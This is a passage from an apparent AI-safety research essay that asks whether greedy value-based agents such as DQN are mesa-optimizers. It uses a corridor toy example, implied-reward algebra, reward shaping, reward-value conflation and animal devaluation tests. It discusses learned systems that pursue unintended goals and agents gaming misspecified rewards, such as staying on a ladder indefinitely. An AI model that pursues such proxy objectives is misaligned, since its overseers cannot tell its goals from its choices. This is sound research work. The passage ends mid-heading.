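In a larger problem, changing the goal would generally mean retraining the network. The argmax can be applied to any scores, but the knowledge of how to reach a particular goal is in the scores. A classifier's argmax can be retargeted to exactly the same extent, so this test doesn't distinguish the two systems either.

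### How much selection the choice supplies

The amount of selection can also be measured. Hubinger and colleagues count optimization power in bits, where each bit cuts the space of possibilities in half. Picking one candidate out of N therefore takes log₂ N bits. For DQN's largest set of actions this is

$$\log_2 18 \approx 4.2 \text{ bits per choice}$$

This is an upper limit, because choosing among joystick actions accomplishes less if several of them have the same effect in a particular game. The corridor agent has two actions, so it supplies at most 1 bit per step.

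Other designs supply similar amounts. Ranking 50 proposed robot movements supplies at most 5.6 bits, and choosing between two options supplies 1. QT-Opt can supply more because its second round builds on its first. Keeping the best 6 of 64 movements in the first round supplies about 3.4 bits, and taking the best of 64 new ones in the second supplies another 6. The total would be about 9.4 bits if the new movements were distributed exactly like the best tenth or so of the original distribution, but a fitted Gaussian will only roughly match that.

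A few bits can still make a practical difference. The robots that Hsieh and colleagues tested succeeded much more often when a critic chose between just two candidates at each decision. The bits also add up over repeated choices. Over 100 choices, a DQN agent selects one of 18¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences, or about 417 bits. But the agent never compares whole sequences, so this number does not describe a search through them.

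The bit count also can't show that a search took place. A list that assigns "right" to every square contains no scores, yet it narrows two actions to one just as the value table does. A greedy agent with random values narrows 18 actions to one, which counts as the full 4.2 bits. The measure is informative only when we also ask where the bits came from, as NicholasKees and janus recommend.

The corridor has three squares with two possible actions in each, so there are eight policies that always take the same action in the same square. Only one steps right in every square, so finding it takes 3 bits. Q-learning found it by updating the table over several episodes. When the agent acts, each comparison recovers 1 of those bits from the table, so adding the agent's 3 bits to the 3 from training would count the same information twice.

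Hubinger and colleagues describe a related division of labor with a toy model. Suppose that training has P bits of optimization power to spend and that the environment contains N different situations, each of which requires its own policy. Producing a system that can supply x bits of optimization in each situation costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over all N situations. The total for each situation is

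$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks, and a system that does more of its own optimization becomes more useful. By the paper's own account, this is a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it helps show what an argmax can contribute. Engineers write the argmax, so training doesn't have to find it, but it can supply at most 4.2 bits per choice among 18 actions. Any further optimization that a more varied environment requires at run time has to come from computation inside the value network. This fits the paper's view that a DQN agent good at chess would probably have learned to search internally.

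### When the choice is programmed and the score is learned

Even if the argmax counts as a weak kind of search, it is not learned during training. The base optimizer produces only a value network, so on a strict reading, the argmax cannot make DQN a mesa-optimizer.

The 2019 paper is not always consistent with this reading. Hubinger and colleagues discuss "hard-coded optimization", in which engineers write the optimization algorithm and only the objective is learned. They propose it as a way to make learned search less useful and to train the mesa-objective directly. They still call the combined system a mesa-optimizer, so their use of the term covers systems in which a hand-written procedure maximizes a learned objective.

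DQN has roughly this structure, but its hand-written part is very weak. Hubinger and colleagues reason that the stronger the explicit optimization is, the less optimization the network itself needs to do. Monte Carlo tree search could do much of the looking ahead for a network. An argmax over 18 values only compares numbers, so it does little to reduce any pressure on the network to learn a search of its own.

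Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, argues that systems with hand-written optimization deserve separate attention. In a steered optimizer, programmers write an algorithm that learns about the world, makes plans and acts. As it runs, another part of the system sends it rewards or other signals that shape what it tries to achieve. Byrnes thinks the human brain works more or less like this. When someone tries a delicious new food, signals from older parts of the brain give the neocortex the goal of eating it again, and the person can then make elaborate plans to get it.

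A DQN agent in training resembles a steered optimizer in that its programmers know the rule it uses to choose actions, while rewards gradually determine which actions it picks. But Byrnes uses "optimizer" for an algorithm that at least sometimes uses foresight to pursue goals, and DQN has no planner for the rewards to steer. Steered optimizers also keep learning while they operate, possibly over a single long lifetime, whereas engineers usually train a DQN agent over many episodes and may then freeze its network.

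The comparison is still useful because it separates not knowing how a system chooses from not knowing what its goals are. With a learned search, we may not know how the system chooses or even whether it has an objective. With a steered optimizer, we know the choosing algorithm because we wrote it, but Byrnes points out that we still don't know what goals the optimizer has at any given time. For a greedy agent, we can find the line of code where the scores determine the action and read every score, but we can't tell from that line whether the scores track the reward, the green marker at the exit, or nothing consistent.

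Hand-writing the choice step therefore doesn't remove the risk that the system will pursue the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues note that training a model to predict the base objective avoids some problems, because training then rewards accurate predictions even when an inaccurate one would have led to better behavior. But the training data still don't determine what the model will predict in unfamiliar situations.

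Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a discussion with Mikulik. Shah wanted readers of the 2019 paper to worry about any system that generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, whatever algorithm it runs, and was concerned that they were concentrating on systems with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. A DQN agent may lack a world model, which would exclude it from the narrower group, but it could still belong to the wider one. Mikulik later thought "mesa-optimisation" was the wrong name for the paper's main idea and would have preferred "learned goal-directedness".

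## What a value function encodes

If a greedy agent has an objective, its value function is the place to look for it. Mikulik thought that a well-trained value function literally represents the agent's objective. In reinforcement learning, though, an objective is normally a reward function, and action values are not rewards. One line of algebra converts action values into rewards, but it works on any table of numbers, even one that is useless as a value function.

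### Four ingredients in one number

In the corridor, stepping right from B has the value 0.9. Changing any of four things would change this number:

- **Reward.** If the right exit paid 2 instead of 1, the value would be 1.8.
- **Discount factor.** With γ = 0.5, it would be 0.5.
- **Dynamics.** If a step right from B failed half the time and left the agent where it was, it would be about 0.82.
- **Later behavior.** If the agent moved at random after this step, it would be about 0.60.

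An action's value doesn't show which sequence of rewards produced it. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode has a value of 0.9. An action that leads to a reward of 0.09 on every step forever has the same value, because the discounted sum is 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

### The implied reward

Suppose we know the dynamics and the discount factor, and assume that the agent will act greedily from the next step on. Only the reward is then unknown, and rearranging the Bellman optimality equation gives it:

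$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

This is the implied reward, the one for which the table of action values would be exactly right. The formula takes an action's total value and subtracts the part that comes from later steps. Applied to the corridor, it gives:

| Step | Value | Leads to | Discounted best value there | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
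| A, left | 0 | Left exit | 0 | 0 |
| A, right | 0.81 | B | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |
| B, left | 0.729 | A | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 | 0 |
| B, right | 0.9 | C | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 |
| C, left | 0.81 | B | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |
| C, right | 1 | Right exit | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the reward that the agent trained on.

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same rearrangement. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for learning from demonstrations, uses a version for agents that choose with some randomness, and proves that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one when the policy is fixed. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) writes the conversion as r = (I − γP)Q, where P is the matrix of probabilities for moving from one state and action to the next. The matrix I − γP is invertible, so Q can also be recovered from r.

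The one exception is a reward that depends on where the agent lands, a case Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If an action leads to either of two squares with equal probability, a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second gives the same action value as a reward of 0.5 in both, so the Q-function determines only the average reward for each action.

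### Every table is optimal for some reward

The formula applies to any table of bounded numbers, whether or not they came from training. By construction, the table satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for its implied reward. Since the equation has only one bounded solution, the table is Q\* for that reward, and an agent that acts greedily on it is optimal. If no entry exceeds B in absolute value, no implied reward exceeds (1 + γ)B in absolute value, so the reward is bounded too.

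Any policy that assigns an action to each state is optimal for some reward function. One such function gives 0 for following the policy and −1 for every other action. Following the policy then earns 0, and no other policy can earn more. A policy that has the agent pace between A and B forever is therefore optimal for a reward of this kind, as is the policy of an agent that has no scores.

Many other rewards would work equally well. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the general condition that every action the policy takes must have the same value as the state, and no other action may have a higher value. We can choose any state values and any shortfalls for the other actions, then calculate a matching reward.

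Saying that an agent "has an objective" is therefore uninformative if it only means that some reward would make the agent's behavior optimal, because that is true of every agent, and even of a bottle cap. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the classical theorems that represent an agent as maximizing expected utility. We may be able to fit a utility function and beliefs to a policy that picks actions at random, but this doesn't show that the policy involved learning anything.

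An implied reward can still be informative if it is simple. In the corridor, a table with five different values implies a single reward at one exit. A table of random numbers would generally imply six unrelated rewards, and listing them would take as much space as listing the table.

### Changing the values without changing the choices

Two agents can make the same choices in every state and still have different implied rewards. The standard way to construct such a pair is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give a learning agent extra guidance. A designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

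$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Whatever one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. Over a whole path starting in s, everything cancels except −Φ(s), which is the same for every path. Each action value in s therefore changes by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Subtracting the same number from the value of every option in a state doesn't change which option has the highest value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it also preserves the ranking of all policies.

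In the corridor, let the potential Φ of each square be its optimal value, which is 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B, 1 in C and 0 at both exits.

| Step | Original reward | Original value | Shaped reward | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| A, right | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| B, left | 0 | 0.729 | −0.171 | −0.171 |
| B, right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, left | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
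| C, right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the shaped values walks to the right exit as before. But its implied reward gives nothing for reaching the exit and only penalizes steps in the wrong direction. An observer who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell whether it was collecting a prize or avoiding penalties.

The shaped values in the last column are the advantages of the original problem, where an action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state. The shaped values equal the shaped rewards because, with this potential, the best shaped value in every square is zero.

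The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, because no later step can subtract it. If the left exit had a potential of 2, leaving that way would add 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the reward, and the agent would walk left from every square.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, multiplying all rewards by a positive number is the only other change guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal.

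Skalse and colleagues work out how much of the reward can be recovered from each kind of evidence when the dynamics are known. A Q-function determines the average reward for every action in each state. The action probabilities of an agent that usually, but not always, picks the best action determine that average only up to reward shaping. A list of the best actions in each state determines even less, because it doesn't show how much better one action is than another.

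### Language models read as Q-functions

Language models pick tokens with certain probabilities, so treating them as value-based agents requires a "soft" version of greedy choice:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here β is a temperature. As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q-value and the agent becomes greedy.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat writing text as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics are fully known because choosing a token always appends it. A language model turns its token scores, or logits, into probabilities using the same formula. We can therefore read its logits as Q-values. If we leave out a term that keeps a fine-tuned model close to its starting point, the implied reward for a token is

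$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$$

where s′ is the text with the token added, and V is zero once the text has ended.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always an optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though they acknowledge that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. This is the same argument as the one about tables, and it also applies to an untrained network with random parameters.

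The logits also contain an arbitrary part. Adding 5 to every logit at one point in a text doesn't change the probabilities there, but it lowers the implied reward for the previous token by 5 and raises that for whichever token comes next by 5. Rafailov and colleagues identify this arbitrary constant with the potential in reward shaping.

Their result is more informative about models fine-tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's probabilities using pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. They show that DPO in effect fits the implied reward to those preferences. In one example, they inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary of a post about a job interview. Both errors showed up in the token-by-token implied rewards, although training had only compared whole answers.

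They also tried beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. With five beams, summaries from their 2.8-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 10–15% more often than without search. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and did worse, which they interpret as a sign of over-optimizing an imperfect reward. These results are some evidence that fine-tuning put reward-like information into the logits.

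Later papers have extended the claim to ordinary pretraining. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Li and others proved in 2025 that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations, but much of the text on the internet does not fit that description. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and concludes that pretraining builds a reward function characterizing the logical consistency of the data. But its proof equates logits with soft Q-values, a step that would work equally well for a model trained on inconsistent text.

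Rewards based on a model's own confidence also cause problems in practice. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) analyzes a method that rewards each token by the logarithm of its probability, and finds that it favors trivial text. The logarithm is highest when the model is certain of the next token, so the most predictable writing gets the highest reward. To correct this bias, the paper compares a specialist model's probabilities with a generalist's.

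Reading logits as values is better justified when engineers choose the reward first and train the logits to match it. *ShiQ* (2025) does this with a loss function derived from Bellman-style equations. Only the optimal policy for the chosen reward minimizes this loss, so training makes the logits approximate values.

### A shut door

The dynamics of text generation never change, because each action appends a token to the text. In other environments, the dynamics do change, and the same value function can then imply a different reward.

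Suppose a door between B and C closes after training, and the corridor agent's table stays frozen. In B, the agent compares 0.729 with 0.9 and steps right. The door blocks it, so it stays in B and repeats the same comparison and step forever.

Pushing now leads back to B, where the best value is 0.9, so the implied reward for each push is

$$0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$$

Collecting 0.09 per step forever is worth 0.9, which matches the value in the table. The implied reward for pushing at the door from the other side is 0.81 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.09, and the other four rewards are unchanged. The table that was optimal for reaching the right exit is now optimal for an agent that receives a small reward each time it pushes at the door from B.

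Both interpretations fit the table perfectly. The reward at the exit explains where the values came from, because they spread backwards from it during training. The reward for pushing describes what the agent will do from now on, but we calculated it only after seeing the door shut. We can't decide between the two from the values alone, because values correspond to a reward only once we specify the dynamics.

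A planner that stored the exit's reward separately could update its model of the corridor. It would then find that no route from B reaches the reward, and would have no reason to keep pushing. The greedy agent could also stop if it kept learning. With a learning rate of 1, two pushes would lower the value of stepping right to 0.729, equal to the value of stepping left.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem when inferring rewards from expert demonstrations. A reward that depends on both state and action can encode facts about the training environment. The advantages in the shaped corridor are an example. Suppose we shut the door and train a new agent from scratch, using those advantages as its reward. The reward is still 0 for pushing right from B and −0.171 for stepping left, so the new agent will also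 push at the door forever.

Fu and colleagues tested this in a small maze where an agent had to go around a wall on the left to reach a goal. They then moved the wall so that the only way past was on the right. Agents trained on rewards that could depend on the action tried to take the old path, which was now blocked. When their method used a reward that depended only on the state, agents consistently reached the goal.

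Fu and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forward and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. A policy copied directly from the intact robot failed to move forward and scored −58.8. They also prove, for a broad class of environments, that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that guarantees the right behavior under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. Action values never have this form, since they depend on the action by definition.

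Skalse and colleagues prove an even less encouraging result for rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches. If the dynamics change for some action, a reward inferred from the old Q-function could give that action any average reward in the new environment. During training, the corridor agent never remained in B after trying to step right, so its values don't limit what the reward for that outcome could be.

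### Recovering the dynamics from the agent

One can also solve the equation for the dynamics instead of the reward. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, assumes that the reward and discount factor are known and that transitions are deterministic. The value of the next state is then (Q(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ, which identifies the next state if no two states have the same value.

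Stepping right from B gives (0.9 − 0) / 0.9 = 1, which is the value of C, so the step leads to C. The table doesn't explicitly record where the step leads, but anyone who knows the reward can work it out. The method can't distinguish the two exits, because both have the value 0. By Adamczyk's bound, the three squares remain identifiable if every value is within about 0.02 of the truth.

If we instead assume that stepping right from B earns a reward of 0.09, the value of the next state is (0.9 − 0.09) / 0.9 = 0.9. That is the value of B, so the step leaves the agent in B. The same table therefore fits both an open door with no reward for the step and a shut door with a reward of 0.09.

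Learning values for more tasks in the same environment provides more equations relating those values to the transition probabilities. *World Value Functions* (2022) trained an agent to learn values for many goals in one environment and then inferred the transition probabilities from them, with some mistakes where the learned values were not close to optimal.

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove a general result that doesn't require access to any values. They consider agents that receive a goal as input, where a goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. They assume that for every goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

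$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent that is optimal on goals of up to 51 steps reveals that probability to within 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent would, the error is at most about 0.14.

In the proof, the agent is given a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices determine the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the dynamics with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

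This doesn't extend to a critic trained on one task. Richens and colleagues state that fully determining the dynamics requires the agent's optimal policy for several goals, and the corridor agent has only one. Its policy is to step right everywhere, which would also be optimal if half of all steps to the right failed. A DQN agent trained on a single Atari game can't be given a new goal either, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The agent's values contain more information than its policy does, but extracting the dynamics from them as Adamczyk does requires already knowing the reward.

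Richens and colleagues' theorem would apply to a greedy agent whose critic takes the goal as an input, if the agent were good enough at achieving goals that take many steps. They also prove that nothing about the dynamics can be recovered from agents that are only good at goals they must achieve on the next step. Where a world model can be recovered, the proof doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

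Two later papers adjust these requirements. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that act with some randomness, although the recovered model is less accurate in the random case. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that an agent may need an accurate model only of the transitions that decide whether it succeeds. For the corridor agent, those transitions would be the three steps to the right exit.

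### Mistaking values for rewards

Using values as rewards for another agent fails badly in the corridor. A designer might try it because values are numbers attached to states and actions, and states with high values are good places to be.

Suppose that an agent receives the value of each square it enters, in addition to the usual reward of 1 for leaving by the right exit. In C, it can leave and collect 1. Or it can step back to B for 0.9, return to C for 1, and repeat. With discounting, shuttling like this is worth

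$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9 \times 1}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{1.8}{0.19} \approx 9.47$$

The agent will never leave, because the values of B and C both predict the same reward at the exit, and the agent counts that prediction again at every step without ever receiving the reward. A greedy agent avoids this because it never adds values together. Values are suited to comparing the actions available now, and become misleading when an agent sums them over time.

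Shaping uses the same values safely because it penalizes the agent for leaving a state as well as rewarding it for arriving. A trip from C to B and back gives a total of −0.19, shuttling forever gives −1, and leaving gives 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can increase its total by looping. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of hand-designed rewards to extra rewards that lacked this structure.

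Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study how little of this confusion is enough to cause serious harm. They say that a substitute reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

In this formula, β is the degree of conflation, not a temperature. The paper evaluates policies by average reward per step rather than discounted return, and defines V\* accordingly.

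Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it reaches the instrumental goal with only a small probability ε. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1 and is useful only because it leads to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal.

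With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps moving takes 102 steps on average to complete the cycle and receives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the substitute reward is 5 at the instrumental goal instead of −1, an agent that stays there receives 5 per step, while one that completes the cycle averages about 1.03. The best policy under the substitute reward is therefore to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

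Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They identify two conditions behind it: the agent can't often return to the high-reward states, and it can easily return to some other state with high value but low reward.

Rewards learned from human choices are a likely source of conflation. A common method has people choose between two short pieces of behavior, on the assumption that they prefer the one that has collected more reward so far. But people also care about what each piece will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the pieces are single steps and people take the future into account, the method learns V\* plus a constant instead of the reward. In their example, M then only has to be slightly above 1 for small ε to produce the worst result.

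Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This looks like conflation, but the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict to hold exactly in real environments.

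Using advantages as rewards is safer in theory because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But according to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and others found in 2024 that agents did poorly in several environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantages.

Another option is to change the assumption about how people choose. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe a method that scores each piece of behavior by the reward collected so far plus the value of the state where it ends. The method learns a reward function and a value function together from the same choices, so a preference for standing at the top of the ladder can count as evidence about what comes next.

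## Whether stored values amount to a goal

The same table of values can fit a reward for reaching an exit and a reward for pushing at a door equally well, so we can't infer an agent's goal from the table. But we can change what the agent would gain from its behavior and see whether the behavior changes. Psychologists devised a test like this for animals in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later explained its results in terms of stored values.

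### Working for unwanted food

A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast two classic accounts of what the rat has learned. Edward Thorndike thought food strengthens a link between the situation and the response, without becoming part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought the animal learns that a particular action leads to a particular outcome. Both accounts explain why the rat presses the lever, but they predict different behavior once it no longer wants the food.

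Adams, Dickinson and colleagues tested this with outcome devaluation, which has three stages:

1. The rat learns to press the lever for food.
2. With no lever available, the experimenters make the food unattractive. They often do this by injecting the rat with lithium chloride after it eats, which makes it ill.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

If pellets still arrived in the third stage, the rat could learn from experience that pressing now has a bad result. Without them, it has to combine two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are bad. The experimenters compare its pressing with that of rats whose food they did not devalue.

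Rats with moderate training, such as four daily sessions, press much less after devaluation, which psychologists call goal-directed behavior. Rats with extensive training, such as fifteen sessions, keep pressing, which psychologists call habitual behavior. Brain damage can shift a rat from one to the other. Drummond and Niv describe experiments in which extensively trained rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still responded to devaluation, while moderately trained rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex did not.

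A more recent version of the test, in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), uses two flavors of a liquid food. Mice worked for one flavor, and before each test they drank either that flavor or the other for 45 minutes. They drank similar amounts both times, so they should have been about equally full. Mice with limited training still pressed less after drinking the flavor they had worked for, so their pressing depended on the particular outcome.

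The evidence for habits is less consistent. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) notes that in many studies, actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, because an animal that still somewhat wants the food has reason to keep working for it.

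### Habits as cached values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that goal-directed behavior and habits come from two kinds of reinforcement learning. Goal-directed behavior comes from a planner that searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes, while habits come from cached values, which are stored estimates of the future reward from each action.

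In their version of the task, the rat presses the lever and then enters a food magazine to collect the pellet. The planner stores the facts that pressing delivers food, that entering the magazine then obtains it, and that the food has a value of 1. The cache stores only two values, 1 for pressing and 1 for entering the magazine afterward. If the food becomes worthless, the planner's next calculation gives 0 for pressing, but the cached value is still 1 because nothing in the cache connects that value to the food.

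The cache stores only each action's total value, so it can't correct that value by subtracting the part that came from food. Suppose an action has a value of 5 because it leads to food worth 3 and water worth 2. If the animal stops wanting the food, the value should fall to 2. But the 5 could also have come from food worth 1 and water worth 4, in which case it should fall to 4.

Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses whichever system is more certain of its estimate. The planner is more certain early on, because a single observation updates its estimates for every action that could lead to that situation. Cached values improve more slowly, but looking them up avoids the error that each step of planning adds. In their simulations, cached values controlled the lever press after enough training, while the planner still controlled entering the magazine, which is one step closer to the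 food.

Daw and colleagues describe habits and planned actions as serving the same ends. On their account, habits rely on cached values, which save computation but introduce some inaccuracy.

A failed devaluation test shows only that behavior doesn't depend on the outcome's current value, so it can't confirm that a habit involves cached values. A rat might keep pressing a lever because pressing has the highest cached value, or because the sight of the lever triggers the response directly. Similarly, a frozen greedy agent and a PPO actor without its critic would both keep acting as before if the outcome were devalued, although only the greedy agent compares cached values.

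### Swapping the exits

We can run a similar test on the corridor by moving the reward of 1 from the right exit to the left exit. A planner given the new reward location goes left from every square. The frozen greedy agent starts in A, one step from the reward, and compares the same two values as before, 0 for left and 0.81 for right. It walks through B and C, leaves by the right exit and gets nothing. It will do this every time because it has no way to use information about the change.

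If the agent keeps learning, it stops using the right exit almost immediately. With a learning rate of 1, the first unrewarded exit lowers the value of stepping right from C to 0. On the next trip, the agent reaches C and turns back.

But the agent doesn't find the new reward. Stepping left from A still has a value of 0, left over from when that exit gave no reward. The value of stepping right from A shrinks as the agent paces up and down, but each update multiplies a positive number by 0.9, so it never reaches 0. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will therefore pace the corridor forever. One random step left from A would solve the problem by raising the value of that step to 1.

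A combined system could do better without any new experience. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes how a planning system might train cached values by supplying examples. In the corridor, a planner that knows about the swap could imagine going left from A, left from B, right from C and right from B, in that order. Updating on these steps would correct the whole table, and the greedy agent would then go left from every square. An animal that responds to devaluation might therefore still be choosing by cached values, if something else has revised them.

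The swap shows that the frozen agent isn't aiming at reward, but it might still be aiming at the right exit. To test this, we can leave the reward where it was and reverse the controls, so that choosing "right" moves the agent left. A planner whose model includes the change and whose goal is the right exit will choose "left". The frozen agent in A chooses "right" and immediately leaves by the left exit. Its values are for actions in particular squares, and they lead to the right exit only while those actions have their usual effects.

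This second test also has a counterpart in psychology. Drummond and Niv explain that on Tolman's account, behavior should respond to changes in whether an action produces its outcome and to changes in the outcome's value.

### The successor representation

An agent can store more than a cached value without storing a full model. One way is the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. It separates predictions of future events from the rewards attached to them.

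In the corridor, only the exits can give a reward, so the agent needs two predictions for each action. Let M<sub>left</sub>(s,a) be the discounted expectation of leaving by the left exit after taking action a in square s, and define M<sub>right</sub>(s,a) in the same way. The agent also stores the reward at each exit, w<sub>left</sub> and w<sub>right</sub>, and calculates action values when it needs them:

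$$Q(s,a) = M_{\text{left}}(s,a)\,w_{\text{left}} + M_{\text{right}}(s,a)\,w_{\text{right}}$$

The predictions are for an agent that takes this action and then behaves as it did at the end of training, stepping right in every square.

| Step | M<sub>left</sub> | M<sub>right</sub> | Value before the swap | Value after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, right | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
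| B, left | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| B, right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, left | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| C, right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before the swap, the agent has the same values as the greedy agent. When it learns about the swap, it exchanges the two rewards, and all six values change at once. In A, it now steps left and collects the reward.

The agent has no preference in B and C. Stepping left from B should be worth 0.9, because the agent could step left again from A. But its prediction for that step is still based on turning round in A and walking to the right exit. The agent has to learn new predictions before it can go left reliably from every square.

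This agent would pass the standard devaluation test. If the right exit were no longer rewarding, every value would fall to 0 and the agent would have no reason to go right. It would pass without simulating any steps, so an animal's sensitivity to devaluation is good evidence that it predicts particular outcomes but weaker evidence that it plans.

The agent would fail the test with reversed controls because its predictions still link choosing "right" to the right exit, and changing the rewards can't correct them.

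### Whether reward is the target

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses a definition that resembles the swap test. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly or search for it.

If the corridor agent's task is to leave by the right exit, then after the swap it can either complete the task or get the reward. The frozen agent completes the task and gets no reward, so it isn't a reward optimizer by this definition.

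Turner discusses one case in which reward would become an agent's target, where the agent acts on value estimates that have converged. If a drug gave an enormous reward but was only available on the other side of the world, its high value would spread backward to the agent's current location, as in the corridor. An agent that maximizes these values would then travel across the world to take the drug.

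Turner thinks this won't happen in practice, because convergence requires the agent to try everything. A real-world agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The corridor learner is a small example of incomplete exploration. It never discovers the reward at the left exit because it never takes the one step that leads there.

This is a good reason to doubt that agents in complicated environments will end up maximizing reward. It is less relevant to the corridor, where an agent that takes some random steps can easily try all six actions. But convergence wouldn't make reward the agent's goal in the sense that devaluation experiments measure. The corridor table had converged to the exact values before the swap, and the agent still walked away from the reward afterward. Converged values produce the best behavior for the reward that was in place when the agent learned them.

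Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that if a system understands the world well, training should favor a policy of choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward. He argued that this policy will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task. His argument relied on gradient descent finding policies that obtain a lot of reward. Turner replied that this describes basic policy gradient methods but not DQN, which is trained to reduce prediction errors instead. The objection could still apply to a value network that learned to model its own reward process, because doing so might make its predictions more accurate.

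### When value and reward part

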